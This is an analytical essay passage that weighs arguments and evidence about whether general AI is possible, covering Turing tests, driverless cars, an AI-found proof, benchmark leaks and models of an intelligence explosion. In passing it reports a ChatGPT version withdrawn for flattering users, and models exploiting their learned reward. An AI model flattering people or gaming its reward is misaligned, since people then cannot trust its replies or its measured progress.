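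A small example shows why the theorem is true. Suppose there are five objects, each either red or blue, and a learner has seen the colours of three. The other two could be red and red, red and blue, blue and red, or blue and blue. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one of these cases, one right in two, and neither right in the last. If all four cases are equally likely, it gets one out of two right on average, the same as guessing. The reasoning is the same for any number of unseen objects. A learner that expects unseen objects to resemble the ones it has seen does no better on average than one that expects the opposite.

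The crucial condition is that all worlds are equally likely. Almost all of these worlds are pure noise. There are about a million possible 20-bit inputs, and so about 2 to the power of a million ways to label them yes or no. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs of at most 1,000 bits, so such programs can produce only a tiny fraction of these labellings. Nearly every labelling therefore has no short description, and seeing part of it gives no information about the rest.

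Our world has more structure than the theorem assumes. Neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar colours, and bread that was nourishing yesterday is nourishing today. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that free lunches do exist when problems have more structure. The kind of network that succeeded on ImageNet, for example, looks for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, which suits photographs but would be useless on noise. People would also do no better than chance when averaged over every conceivable problem, so the theorem shows that "general" can't mean "good at every conceivable problem".

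### General at what?

Angshul Majumdar developed this point in January 2026. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that calling a system generally intelligent has no definite meaning until someone specifies a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of success, and a budget of time, data and computing power. On this account, a system's generality is its average score,

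G(A) = E[score of A on task τ], for τ drawn from the chosen distribution

and a different distribution may give a different verdict. A system "capable of any task" is impossible if the tasks include the halting problem, and if someone leaves out the impossible tasks, the choice of what remains does most of the work. Majumdar also rejects "human-level" as a definition, because people differ greatly and are themselves adapted to a narrow range of tasks.

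He is right about the first kind of claim, but the second is less of a problem. Landgrebe and Smith's definition refers to the problems of the human world, which form a family of tasks, though its boundaries are vague. An employer doesn't need a theory of intelligence in general to find out whether a machine does a job as well as the staff. Majumdar's argument also doesn't help sceptics, because if "AGI" is undefined without a set of tasks, so is the claim that AGI is impossible.

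Majumdar also proves that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution of tasks can turn an AGI into a non-AGI. How worrying this is depends on what counts as small. If scores run from 0 to 1 and only 1% of the probability moves to other tasks, the average score can change by at most 0.01, so the system stops counting as an AGI only if it was already close to the pass mark. The result is more worrying if a small change means rewording every task slightly, since a system might solve the old versions and fail the new ones.

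Finally, he applies Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result about the halting problem, to show that no computable procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it is an AGI. He concludes that self-improvement is ill-posed if it relies on a system certifying its own general intelligence. But a system could test its successor on a large sample of tasks instead, which is how engineers judge most software.

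### The exponential time hypothesis

In October 2026, computer scientists learned that one of their standard beliefs about intractability, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), was wrong. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had formulated ETH, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, around the turn of the century. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) summarises it as the claim that the hardest cases of satisfiability problems such as 3-SAT take exponential time. Any algorithm for 3-SAT would then need at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero.

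An OpenAI model refuted this with an algorithm whose running time, according to Aaronson (2026), grows roughly like

exp(n/√log n)

This eventually falls below 2ᶜⁿ for every positive c, but very slowly. When n is a million, n/√log n is still about a quarter of n. The algorithm has no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in a computer's memory.

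The consequences are mostly theoretical. Researchers had used ETH and a stronger version, SETH, to argue that many other problems have no faster algorithms. The University of Washington's *CSE599 Spring 2024 Notes* (2024) describe how this work linked everyday problems to satisfiability. In 2015, Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk showed that if SETH is true, no algorithm can find the number of edits separating two strings of length n in much less than n² steps. SETH is false too, so this argument no longer gives any reason to think that a much faster algorithm is impossible, though there may not be one.

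The refutation of ETH does not undermine the Ingenia theorem. Hirahara proved NP-hardness without assuming ETH, and the contradiction in the last step needs only NP ⊄ BPP. A 3-SAT algorithm would threaten that assumption only if it ran in polynomial time, and exp(n/√log n) grows faster than any polynomial. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the refutation does not establish that P equals NP, and the question remains open.

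It does weaken van Rooij and her colleagues' claim that scaling up to situations of human complexity would take an "astronomical" amount of resources. NP-hardness alone never implied that, even if P ≠ NP, because a running time can grow faster than every polynomial and still be manageable at the sizes people care about. ETH was the usual reason for expecting exponential growth.

Problems that are hard in the worst case can also often be solved in practice. According to lecture notes from MIT, programs often solve satisfiability problems very efficiently, although they fail on some cases that arise in practice. In June 2026, before the refutation, Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) used the name "Optiland" for a world in which AI and other advances provide most of the benefits people once expected from a proof that P = NP, while secret codes remain unbreakable.

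## How the thesis fares against what AI systems have done

General arguments about complexity do not settle what a particular machine will be able to do in practice. Landgrebe and Smith have also made predictions, some of them specific enough to compare with results.

| Year | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No machine will master human dialogue, and most people who talk to one will soon notice that something is wrong | People who can't tell the machine from a person, or who can discuss anything with it without making allowances |
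| 2019 | Reinforcement learning cannot produce convincing dialogue | A convincing chatbot trained in this way |
| 2021–22 | Machines will not cope with open environments such as road traffic | Driverless cars that are at least as safe as human drivers |
| 2022 | No machine will ever have the general cognitive performance of a crow | A robot that deals with unfamiliar surroundings as well as a crow does |
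| 2026 | Models will not cope with sequences of tokens that were absent from their training data | A model that solves a problem nobody had solved before |

The prediction about traffic is partly an inference. In 2021 Landgrebe and Smith used a driverless car to illustrate why artificial agents struggle in complex surroundings. A year later, in the University at Buffalo's announcement of the book, Smith said that machine learning can beat people in confined settings with fixed rules, but can't necessarily discover the rules of just any activity in an "open environment".

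### Holding a conversation

In 2019 the evidence supported Landgrebe and Smith. Chatbots gave bland replies such as "I'm OK" and became less coherent as a conversation went on. GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT, correctly answered only 4.1% of the questions in one test. Landgrebe and Smith concluded that most people would quickly sense something abnormal about a machine, because it has no intentions and so cannot react properly as a conversation develops.

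They also expected reinforcement learning to fail, because a conversation, unlike a game of Go, has no score that a program could use as a reward. Engineers have since got round this by learning the reward from people. Workers compare pairs of replies, and a second network gives each reply a score r, fitted so that the probability of people preferring reply A to reply B is

1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

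If A scores two points more than B, for example, people should prefer A about 88% of the time. The chatbot then practises by itself with r as its reward. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the replies of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. It trained ChatGPT in much the same way. The score is only a stand-in for what people want, and models learn to exploit it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users too much. Still, the flawed reward was good enough to produce convincing dialogue.

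The best evidence on whether people can tell a machine from a person comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). A judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Across 1,023 games with several machines, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to act like an introverted young person who uses slang. They therefore picked it more often than the real person. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, only 23% of the time, so they weren't just guessing. In a further 396 games lasting fifteen minutes, judges picked GPT-5, given the same instructions, 59% of the time.

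Without the instructions about personality, GPT-4.5's win rate fell to 36%. Some critics would call the slang a trick. Jones and Bergen reply that although a machine can fail for superficial reasons, it can't succeed by tricks alone, because in every game it has to seem more human than an actual person.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. They set no time limit and used the benchmark from Turing's original paper, a man pretending to be a woman. A machine passes if judges do no better at spotting it than at spotting the man. Judges identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games but the man in only 16 of 37. They spent an average of about 14 minutes on games with the machine and 24 on games with the man.

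The extra time probably doesn't explain the difference, since the length of a game had no significant effect on accuracy and GPT-5 passed in fifteen-minute games. The model and its instructions are more likely causes. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and Temtsin and colleagues told it to answer in formal language. GPT-4o, a related model, fooled Jones and Bergen's judges only 21% of the time when it wasn't told to adopt a personality that used slang. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes a smaller experiment in which 17 people and 19 language models chatted in groups and all judged one another. Again, some models passed for people and others didn't.

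Landgrebe and Smith can fairly say that they never relied on this test. In 2019 they already denied that passing it, in the form Turing described, was a useful criterion for AGI. They asked for a machine that could discuss an open-ended variety of topics without its partner having to make any special effort, which is much harder than fooling a stranger for fifteen minutes. Most of Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions, and only 12% of the games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or told the machine to ignore its instructions. That fits the idea that models depend on familiar patterns, although skilful judges may have been the ones who tried these tactics.

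So the prediction that people would soon notice has failed, at least for short text conversations, but the claim that no machine will fully master dialogue has not been refuted. The reviewer for Astral Codex Ten made a similar distinction in 2023, judging that language models had mastered syntax and were making progress with meaning, but left open whether they would master the use of language in context.

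Medical diagnosis is a better test of whether a machine can ask the right questions. *Building Medical Superintelligence*, published by Microsoft AI in October 2026, describes a study in *Science* in which its system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians diagnosed simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system diagnosed 83% correctly and the physicians, who could consult reference materials, 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Simulated patients don't panic or hide embarrassing symptoms, so these results don't show that the system could run a clinic. But it did choose its next question based on the last answer, which is a large part of what Landgrebe and Smith thought machines could not do.

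### Driving in traffic

The driverless taxi company Waymo has the longest public safety record. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million miles of driving with no one at the wheel with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The 85% figure is quite uncertain because serious crashes were rare. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, counted two insurance claims for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles, where it would have expected about 26 from human drivers.

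Over such distances, deaths are too rare to compare. American roads see about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars were exactly as dangerous as that, the probability of covering n miles without a death would be about

e^(−1.1n/100,000,000)

and this drops below 5% only after roughly 270 million miles.

Waymo also chooses where its cars drive, maps those areas in detail and employs staff who can advise a car remotely. Rare situations remain the main difficulty. Darcy Bullock of Purdue University told Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 38* that bad weather, erratic motorists and other things that stress human drivers also stress the machines. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic. The company explained that the cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but that they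 sometimes sent requests for staff to confirm, and a surge of these requests created a backlog. Landgrebe and Smith's argument would lead one to expect this kind of failure, in which a routine problem occurred in hundreds of places at once and caused trouble that the engineers had not prepared for.

Another incident resembles their example of a child who runs into the road after a ball. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6, and estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. That estimate comes from the company's own model, but human drivers can also fail to stop in time.

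City streets are an open environment by any ordinary standard, because nobody can list in advance what may happen on them. The safety record therefore counts against the prediction about traffic, unless "coping" means driving anywhere in the world without help.

### Crows and robots

The prediction about crows has held up best. In 2018 Auguste von Bayern and colleagues gave eight New Caledonian crows a box with food inside and hollow pieces too short to reach it. Four of the birds, with no training in combining objects, fitted pieces together to make a longer tool. One of them also built tools from three and four pieces. The same birds can fly, find food and avoid predators, and no robot comes close to doing all of this.

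Some researchers have given machines tests taken from animal psychology. In 2024 Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues had language models control a character in a virtual arena, where it had to find food behind barriers or out of sight. The models solved some of the tasks, but children did better. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, which gave newer general-purpose language models a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This is remarkable for a general-purpose language model, but a robot that failed at everyday tasks four times in ten would be of little use in a home.

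Robots do better in factories. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid robot had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a demonstration rather than regular work, and a production line is the sort of confined setting in which Landgrebe and Smith expect narrow AI to succeed.

Machines trail people in some purely intellectual work as well, including the invention of new methods for AI research. Still, it's hard to say whether a system that can diagnose rare diseases but can't reliably tidy a room has "the general cognitive performance" of a crow. If the phrase means doing everything a crow does at least as well as a crow, machines are far behind. If it means an average over many tasks, the answer depends on which tasks are included. Neither reading gives a reason to think the gap comes from a mathematical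 barrier rather than the difficulty of building and training robots.

### A proof that no one had written

Landgrebe and Smith published the newest prediction, the one about token sequences, on 9 October 2026. Answers to ordinary prompts already contradict its literal wording, and a more severe test followed six weeks later.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the function

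ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum is finite when the real part of the complex number s is greater than 1, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to other values of s. The hypothesis is that every zero of ζ(s), apart from the negative even numbers, has real part ½. The real parts of the zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A simple formula estimates how many primes there are up to x, and the hypothesis implies that its error never exceeds a constant times √x · ln x. Computers had already confirmed the hypothesis for roughly the first twelve trillion zeros.

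On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A small program at the core of Lean verifies that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so reviewers need to check only that the definitions and the final statement mean what they should and that no extra assumption has been added. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, and computer checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed that one too.

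Nobody had a proof before, so the training data cannot have contained one. The proof is a very long sequence of tokens, and Lean would have rejected it if a single step were invalid. The prediction therefore fails even if it covers only previously unsolved problems.

They could reply that a human helped. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, but guiding a collaborator towards a proof does not mean supplying all of its steps. Alpöge has also said, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

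A better reply is that mathematics, like Go, is a closed world, where fixed rules determine which steps are correct and a computer can check them. On this view, the proof is new in the way a new game of Go is new, and it doesn't show that machines can handle situations whose rules nobody has written down. Mathematics does differ from such situations, and the difference explains why AI has advanced faster in mathematics than in housework. But this reply changes the prediction, which was about token sequences and made no exception for mathematics.

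Landgrebe and Smith could also appeal to Scheler's definition, under which an intelligent response comes suddenly and without trial and error. Finding the proof probably took a lot of trial and error. But Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's last theorem for seven years, announced a proof with a gap in it, and needed another year to repair it. A definition that excludes Claude's work for this reason would also exclude most of the best human mathematics.

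Landgrebe and Smith cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) as evidence that models already fail on new sequences. Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave puzzles of increasing size to "reasoning models", which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs one at a time between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs take 31 and fifteen take 32,767. The models did well on small stacks, but their accuracy fell to zero as the stacks grew, even when the instructions included a method for solving the puzzle.

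Alex Lawsen replied that the larger puzzles required more text than the models could produce, and that the models did much better when asked for a short program that would print the moves. He also noticed that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution, so no model could have solved them. One result does support Landgrebe and Smith. A model that could make 31 correct moves with the discs failed on a solvable river crossing of only 11 moves, perhaps because it had seen few examples of that kind. Familiarity clearly helped these models, but they date from early 2025, and a weakness in them is poor evidence about all future machines.

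### Leaks, flaws and targets

Landgrebe and Smith distrust most of the evidence for progress in AI because it comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions or tasks. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, on which the best models scored nearly 80%. A model solves a problem if its changes to the code pass the project's tests. In February 2026 OpenAI announced it would stop reporting scores on this benchmark. It had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

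Leaked solutions inflate a model's score, while tests that reject correct work lower it. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that the model had failed. It amounts to 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%.

When a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, came out in 2025, leading models scored about 23%. Landgrebe and Smith see the drop as a sign of how much leaks had raised the old scores, though they admit that harder tasks explain part of it. By December 2025 OpenAI was reporting 55.6% for GPT-5.2. Some of the new problems may have leaked as well, but the first score was clearly not an upper limit.

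Other findings support their suspicion more directly. Chunyuan Deng and colleagues hid one of the wrong answers in multiple-choice questions and asked models to fill it in. GPT-4 produced the exact wording 57% of the time on one well-known benchmark, which is hard to explain unless it had seen the questions. On Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two anonymous replies. Shivalika Singh and colleagues found in 2025 that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, luck alone would probably have put the top one about two standard errors above its true rating. The general problem, that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it, is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

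Leaks could have affected the medical study, since the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes its cases and models may have been trained on them. They can't explain the Turing test results, because the judges made up their questions as they went along. They also can't explain the driving record or the weather forecasts that meteorologists issue in advance and check afterwards, because both depend on events that had not yet happened when engineers trained the systems.

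The complaint about poorly constructed tests is also fair for some of the other results. Five minutes of small talk is a weak test of conversation, simulated patients are easier to deal with than real ones, and a hundred attempts by a simulated robot leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The complaint doesn't apply to the proof, because its validity doesn't depend on how a test was designed.

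Companies seek headlines and publicise their successes more than their failures, so their demonstrations are a poor guide to how often a system works. But Goodhart's law matters only when a measure can improve without progress toward the goal behind it, as when a model raises its benchmark score without getting better at programming. If a company aims for fewer injuries per mile on the same roads and counts them honestly, meeting that target means fewer people get hurt.

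### What could settle the question

Landgrebe and Smith concede that faulty benchmarks don't prove their thesis, since a flaw in one test shows only that this test can't establish what models can do. They also accept that models still make measurable, if slower, progress on tests designed to prevent leaks.

They expect machines to fail a test that uses data from non-ergodic processes, keeps these data out of training, renews them continually and resists attempts to optimise for it. But a few paragraphs earlier they say they are confident that nobody can design an evaluation that detects lasting reliability without itself becoming a target for optimisation. If both statements are right, nobody can run the test that would prove them wrong.

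The meaning of "novel" raises a similar difficulty. Landgrebe and Smith have said that ChatGPT can respond only to prompts about the contents of its training material, and that people deserve the credit for anything creative in a program's output, just as they do for Cologne Cathedral. A defender who reasons this way can explain away any success by saying that the machine's training covered the problem or that its designers really solved it. The claim that machines cannot deal with novelty then rules out nothing a machine might do. It can be tested only if someone says which situations are novel before a machine attempts them.

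No number of failed attempts to build AGI could prove that it will never exist, though one success would disprove that claim. Those who believe AGI is possible can answer any failure by asking for more time. A useful test would therefore require both sides to make predictions that could soon be proved wrong.

Sceptics could write several hundred tasks after a developer has finished training a model, and keep them secret until the test begins. The model and a group of ordinary people would attempt the same tasks with the same tools and amount of time. Wherever possible, the judges would not know whose work they were marking. With 400 tasks on each side, a gap of more than about seven percentage points would be unlikely to come from chance. The sceptics would then write new tasks for the next model. A developer could optimise for such a test only by making its models better at tasks they had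 never seen, which is the ability in dispute.

Landgrebe and Smith have already suggested some of the tasks. They say no one can engineer a machine that deals with a heckler by making a witty reply or looks after young children in a playground. An audience could already judge the first. The second would need a capable robot and, to begin with, actors or a simulation in place of the children. Other tasks, such as joining a team and learning how its members work, could last for months, since short tests favour machines that make a good first impression.

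If machines matched people over several rounds, including on the physical tasks, the sceptics should accept that the thesis is false. Landgrebe and Smith could still deny that such a machine was intelligent in Scheler's sense, but it would count as an AGI under the second half of their definition. If several generations of models made no progress on new tasks that ordinary people find easy, despite far more computing power and better robots, believers in AGI should take this as evidence of a real barrier.

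## How self-improving AI could lead to an intelligence explosion, and what could stop it

If a machine passed a fair test of general intelligence, that would disprove the impossibility thesis, but it wouldn't show that far more intelligent machines were about to arrive. People who accept that AGI is possible disagree about whether they would soon follow. Much of the disagreement is about how quickly research gets harder as it advances, which economists have begun to measure.

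### From Good to Chalmers

The argument for an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine*, Good (1966, usually dated 1965) imagined a machine far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of these activities, the machine could design better ones, and Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good also thought that building it would require a better understanding of the brain or of thought, but developers have built language models largely without one.

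Good expected such a machine by 2000. In 1993 Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, a period that ends in about four years.

Some versions of the argument rely on speed alone. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, and the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and all together they take 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years. This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work.

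Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separates this speed explosion from an explosion of intelligence and sets out the argument for the latter. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
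2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so he claims much less than most people who predict an explosion. Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters", where defeaters include disasters, a lack of interest in building such systems, and deliberate prevention.

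Landgrebe and Smith reject the first premise. Chalmers supports the second by arguing that people will probably create AI by a method they can improve. Improving some methods wouldn't produce greater intelligence. Parents produce human-level intelligence, but getting better at reproduction wouldn't make their children geniuses, and a more accurate copy of a brain would be no more intelligent than the original. But developers who reach human level by training a network can look for a better training algorithm or train for longer.

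The argument depends most on its third premise, that the first AI+ will design a more intelligent successor, which will design another, and so on. Chalmers says this chain depends on a "proportionality thesis", that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next system. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and keep halving, intelligence rises by only about 21% in total, however many generations follow.

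Chalmers finds the thesis plausible because small differences in ability seem to lead to large differences in what people design. Turing's work led to the computer, while an average person would have produced nothing comparable. But Turing worked at the start of a field, when many of the easiest discoveries were still available, so his success gives little reason to think the hundredth improvement will come as easily as the first. In 2012 Chalmers said he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his paper had concentrated on this thesis.

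### A model of the feedback loop

Economists approach the problem with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given set of chips can do, and let R be research effort. Leaving out a constant, A grows at the proportional rate

(1/A) · dA/dt = R^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If it is ½, for example, a company needs four times as many researchers to double the pace. The exponent β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as the software improves. Progress would slow if the number of researchers stayed constant, and companies have avoided this by hiring.

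Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up only if λ is greater than β, which means r = λ/β exceeds 1. This ratio, the returns to research, is also the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once, so economists can estimate it from the work of human researchers.

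Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 1, two cases show the difference:

- If r = 1.5, the factor is 2^(−0.5) ≈ 0.71. All the doublings together take 1 + 0.71 + 0.50 + 0.35 + … ≈ 3.4 times as long as the first. If the first takes six months, infinitely many are over in about twenty months.
- If r = 0.7, the factor is 2^0.3 ≈ 1.23. Each doubling takes 23% longer than the last, so progress continues but keeps slowing down.

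Setting β = 1 keeps the arithmetic simple, but when r = 1.5 it makes λ equal to 1.5 too, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, in effect set λ = 1 instead. Each doubling then takes about 0.79 times as long as the previous one if r = 1.5, for a total of 4.8 times the first doubling, and about 1.35 times as long if r = 0.7. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates also depends on λ.

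Progress can also be rapid even as it slows. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. They consider this roughly comparable to recent progress from software and hardware combined.

The model has to fail at some point. With r = 1.5, β = 1 and A = 1 at the start, the solution is

A = 1/(1 − t/2)²

which becomes infinite at t = 2. As Landgrebe and Smith mention, this hyperbolic kind of growth is where the singularity got its name. No real quantity becomes infinite, and a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, so r must eventually fall towards zero, even before physical limits on energy and hardware come into it.

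Nobody knows how much AI could improve before progress stopped. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and the age of 30, while the largest AI systems of early 2025 took nearly 10²⁶ operations to train. If so, AI training could become almost a hundred times more efficient just by matching the efficiency of human learning. However, the comparison leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain beforehand, and estimates of the brain's computing power are very rough.

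### What the estimates of r show

To estimate r, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In computer vision, for instance, the computing power needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The research group Epoch AI compared this rate with growth in the number of people who had published papers in the field.

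*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) presents such estimates for several fields. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists them with Tadepalli's own and several others, including those by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of the research organisation Forethought and by Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI.

| Estimate by | Field | Central r | Range |
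|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but nearly all the ranges run from below 1 to above it. Eth and Davidson, who also work with Forethought, put r at roughly 1 to 4 after allowing for improvements that these estimates miss, such as AI systems learning to do entirely new things. They then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 because past progress happened while computing power was growing rapidly. They gave a 30% to 60% chance that software progress would accelerate by itself once AI could do all AI research, provided hardware stayed fixed and people didn't intervene.

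Tadepalli, who works at GovAI, concentrates on the cost of running models, since this determines how many AI researchers a company can afford to run. His main evidence is the falling price of getting a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions from models that anyone can download. Allowing for cheaper hardware, the cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. He pools this with three estimates of training efficiency and concludes that efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. More precisely,

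r ≈ ln 2.51 / ln 2.36 ≈ 1.07

This is too close to 1 to settle the question, and the four estimates behind it differ by a factor of more than ten. In the lowest, improvements that work equally well at every scale multiplied efficiency by only about 2.6 between 2012 and 2023, which alone would put r at about 0.1. Most of the other gains came from changes that help large models more than small ones, and such gains might stop if companies stopped adding chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests a more hopeful explanation, that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because companies were building large models.

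Tadepalli also objects that the standard model treats quantity and quality as interchangeable, which implies that a large enough crowd of first-year computing students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore adds a second condition, that the share of research tasks only people can do must shrink fast enough. Otherwise these tasks limit overall progress, however cheap the automated ones become.

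He estimates how fast this share is shrinking from the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and on his assumptions each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. The second condition looks easier to meet, since a ratio above 1 is enough and the estimate is 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22). Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, partly because the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

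Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much each new model would have to raise research productivity for the loop to sustain itself. They take r to be about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimate that it rises by about 0.065 points for every 1% gain in efficiency. Each extra point would then have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

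Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that estimate is probably too high, but even a fourfold gain is only about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At 15% per point, research would have become more than nine times as productive.

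They expect the figure to rise, and there are signs of a speed-up. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) cites a November assessment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It found that Anthropic's models had been improving at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI itself was probably causing most of the current acceleration. However, a speed-up at a growing company doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating with a fixed number of staff and chips.

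### Running out of computing power

AI researchers would need chips for their experiments as well as for their own thinking. How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Let K be the computing power available for experiments and L the amount of research labour, human or artificial, and start both at 1. If labour is a poor substitute for experiments, research effort might be

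R = 1/(½/K + ½/L)

and if it is a good one,

R = (½√K + ½√L)²

With K unchanged, a hundredfold increase in L raises R to about 30 under the second formula but only to 1.98 under the first, where R cannot exceed 2 however much labour is added. If the first formula is right, AI researchers soon run out of useful work, and the loop stalls unless ideas get easier to find as software improves.

Economists measure this difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is ½ in the first formula and 2 in the second. If σ is below 1, a shortage of chips would eventually stop the loop. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so they examined how far the companies shifted from staff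 to chips.

Their first model counts raw computing power and gives σ = 2.58, so labour can easily replace computing. Their second counts the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, which have become much more expensive. It gives σ = −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean labour can't replace such experiments at all.

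The data can't show which model is right. They include only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company spent a third as much computing power on research as on training. An error in that fraction would matter little if the true fraction had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

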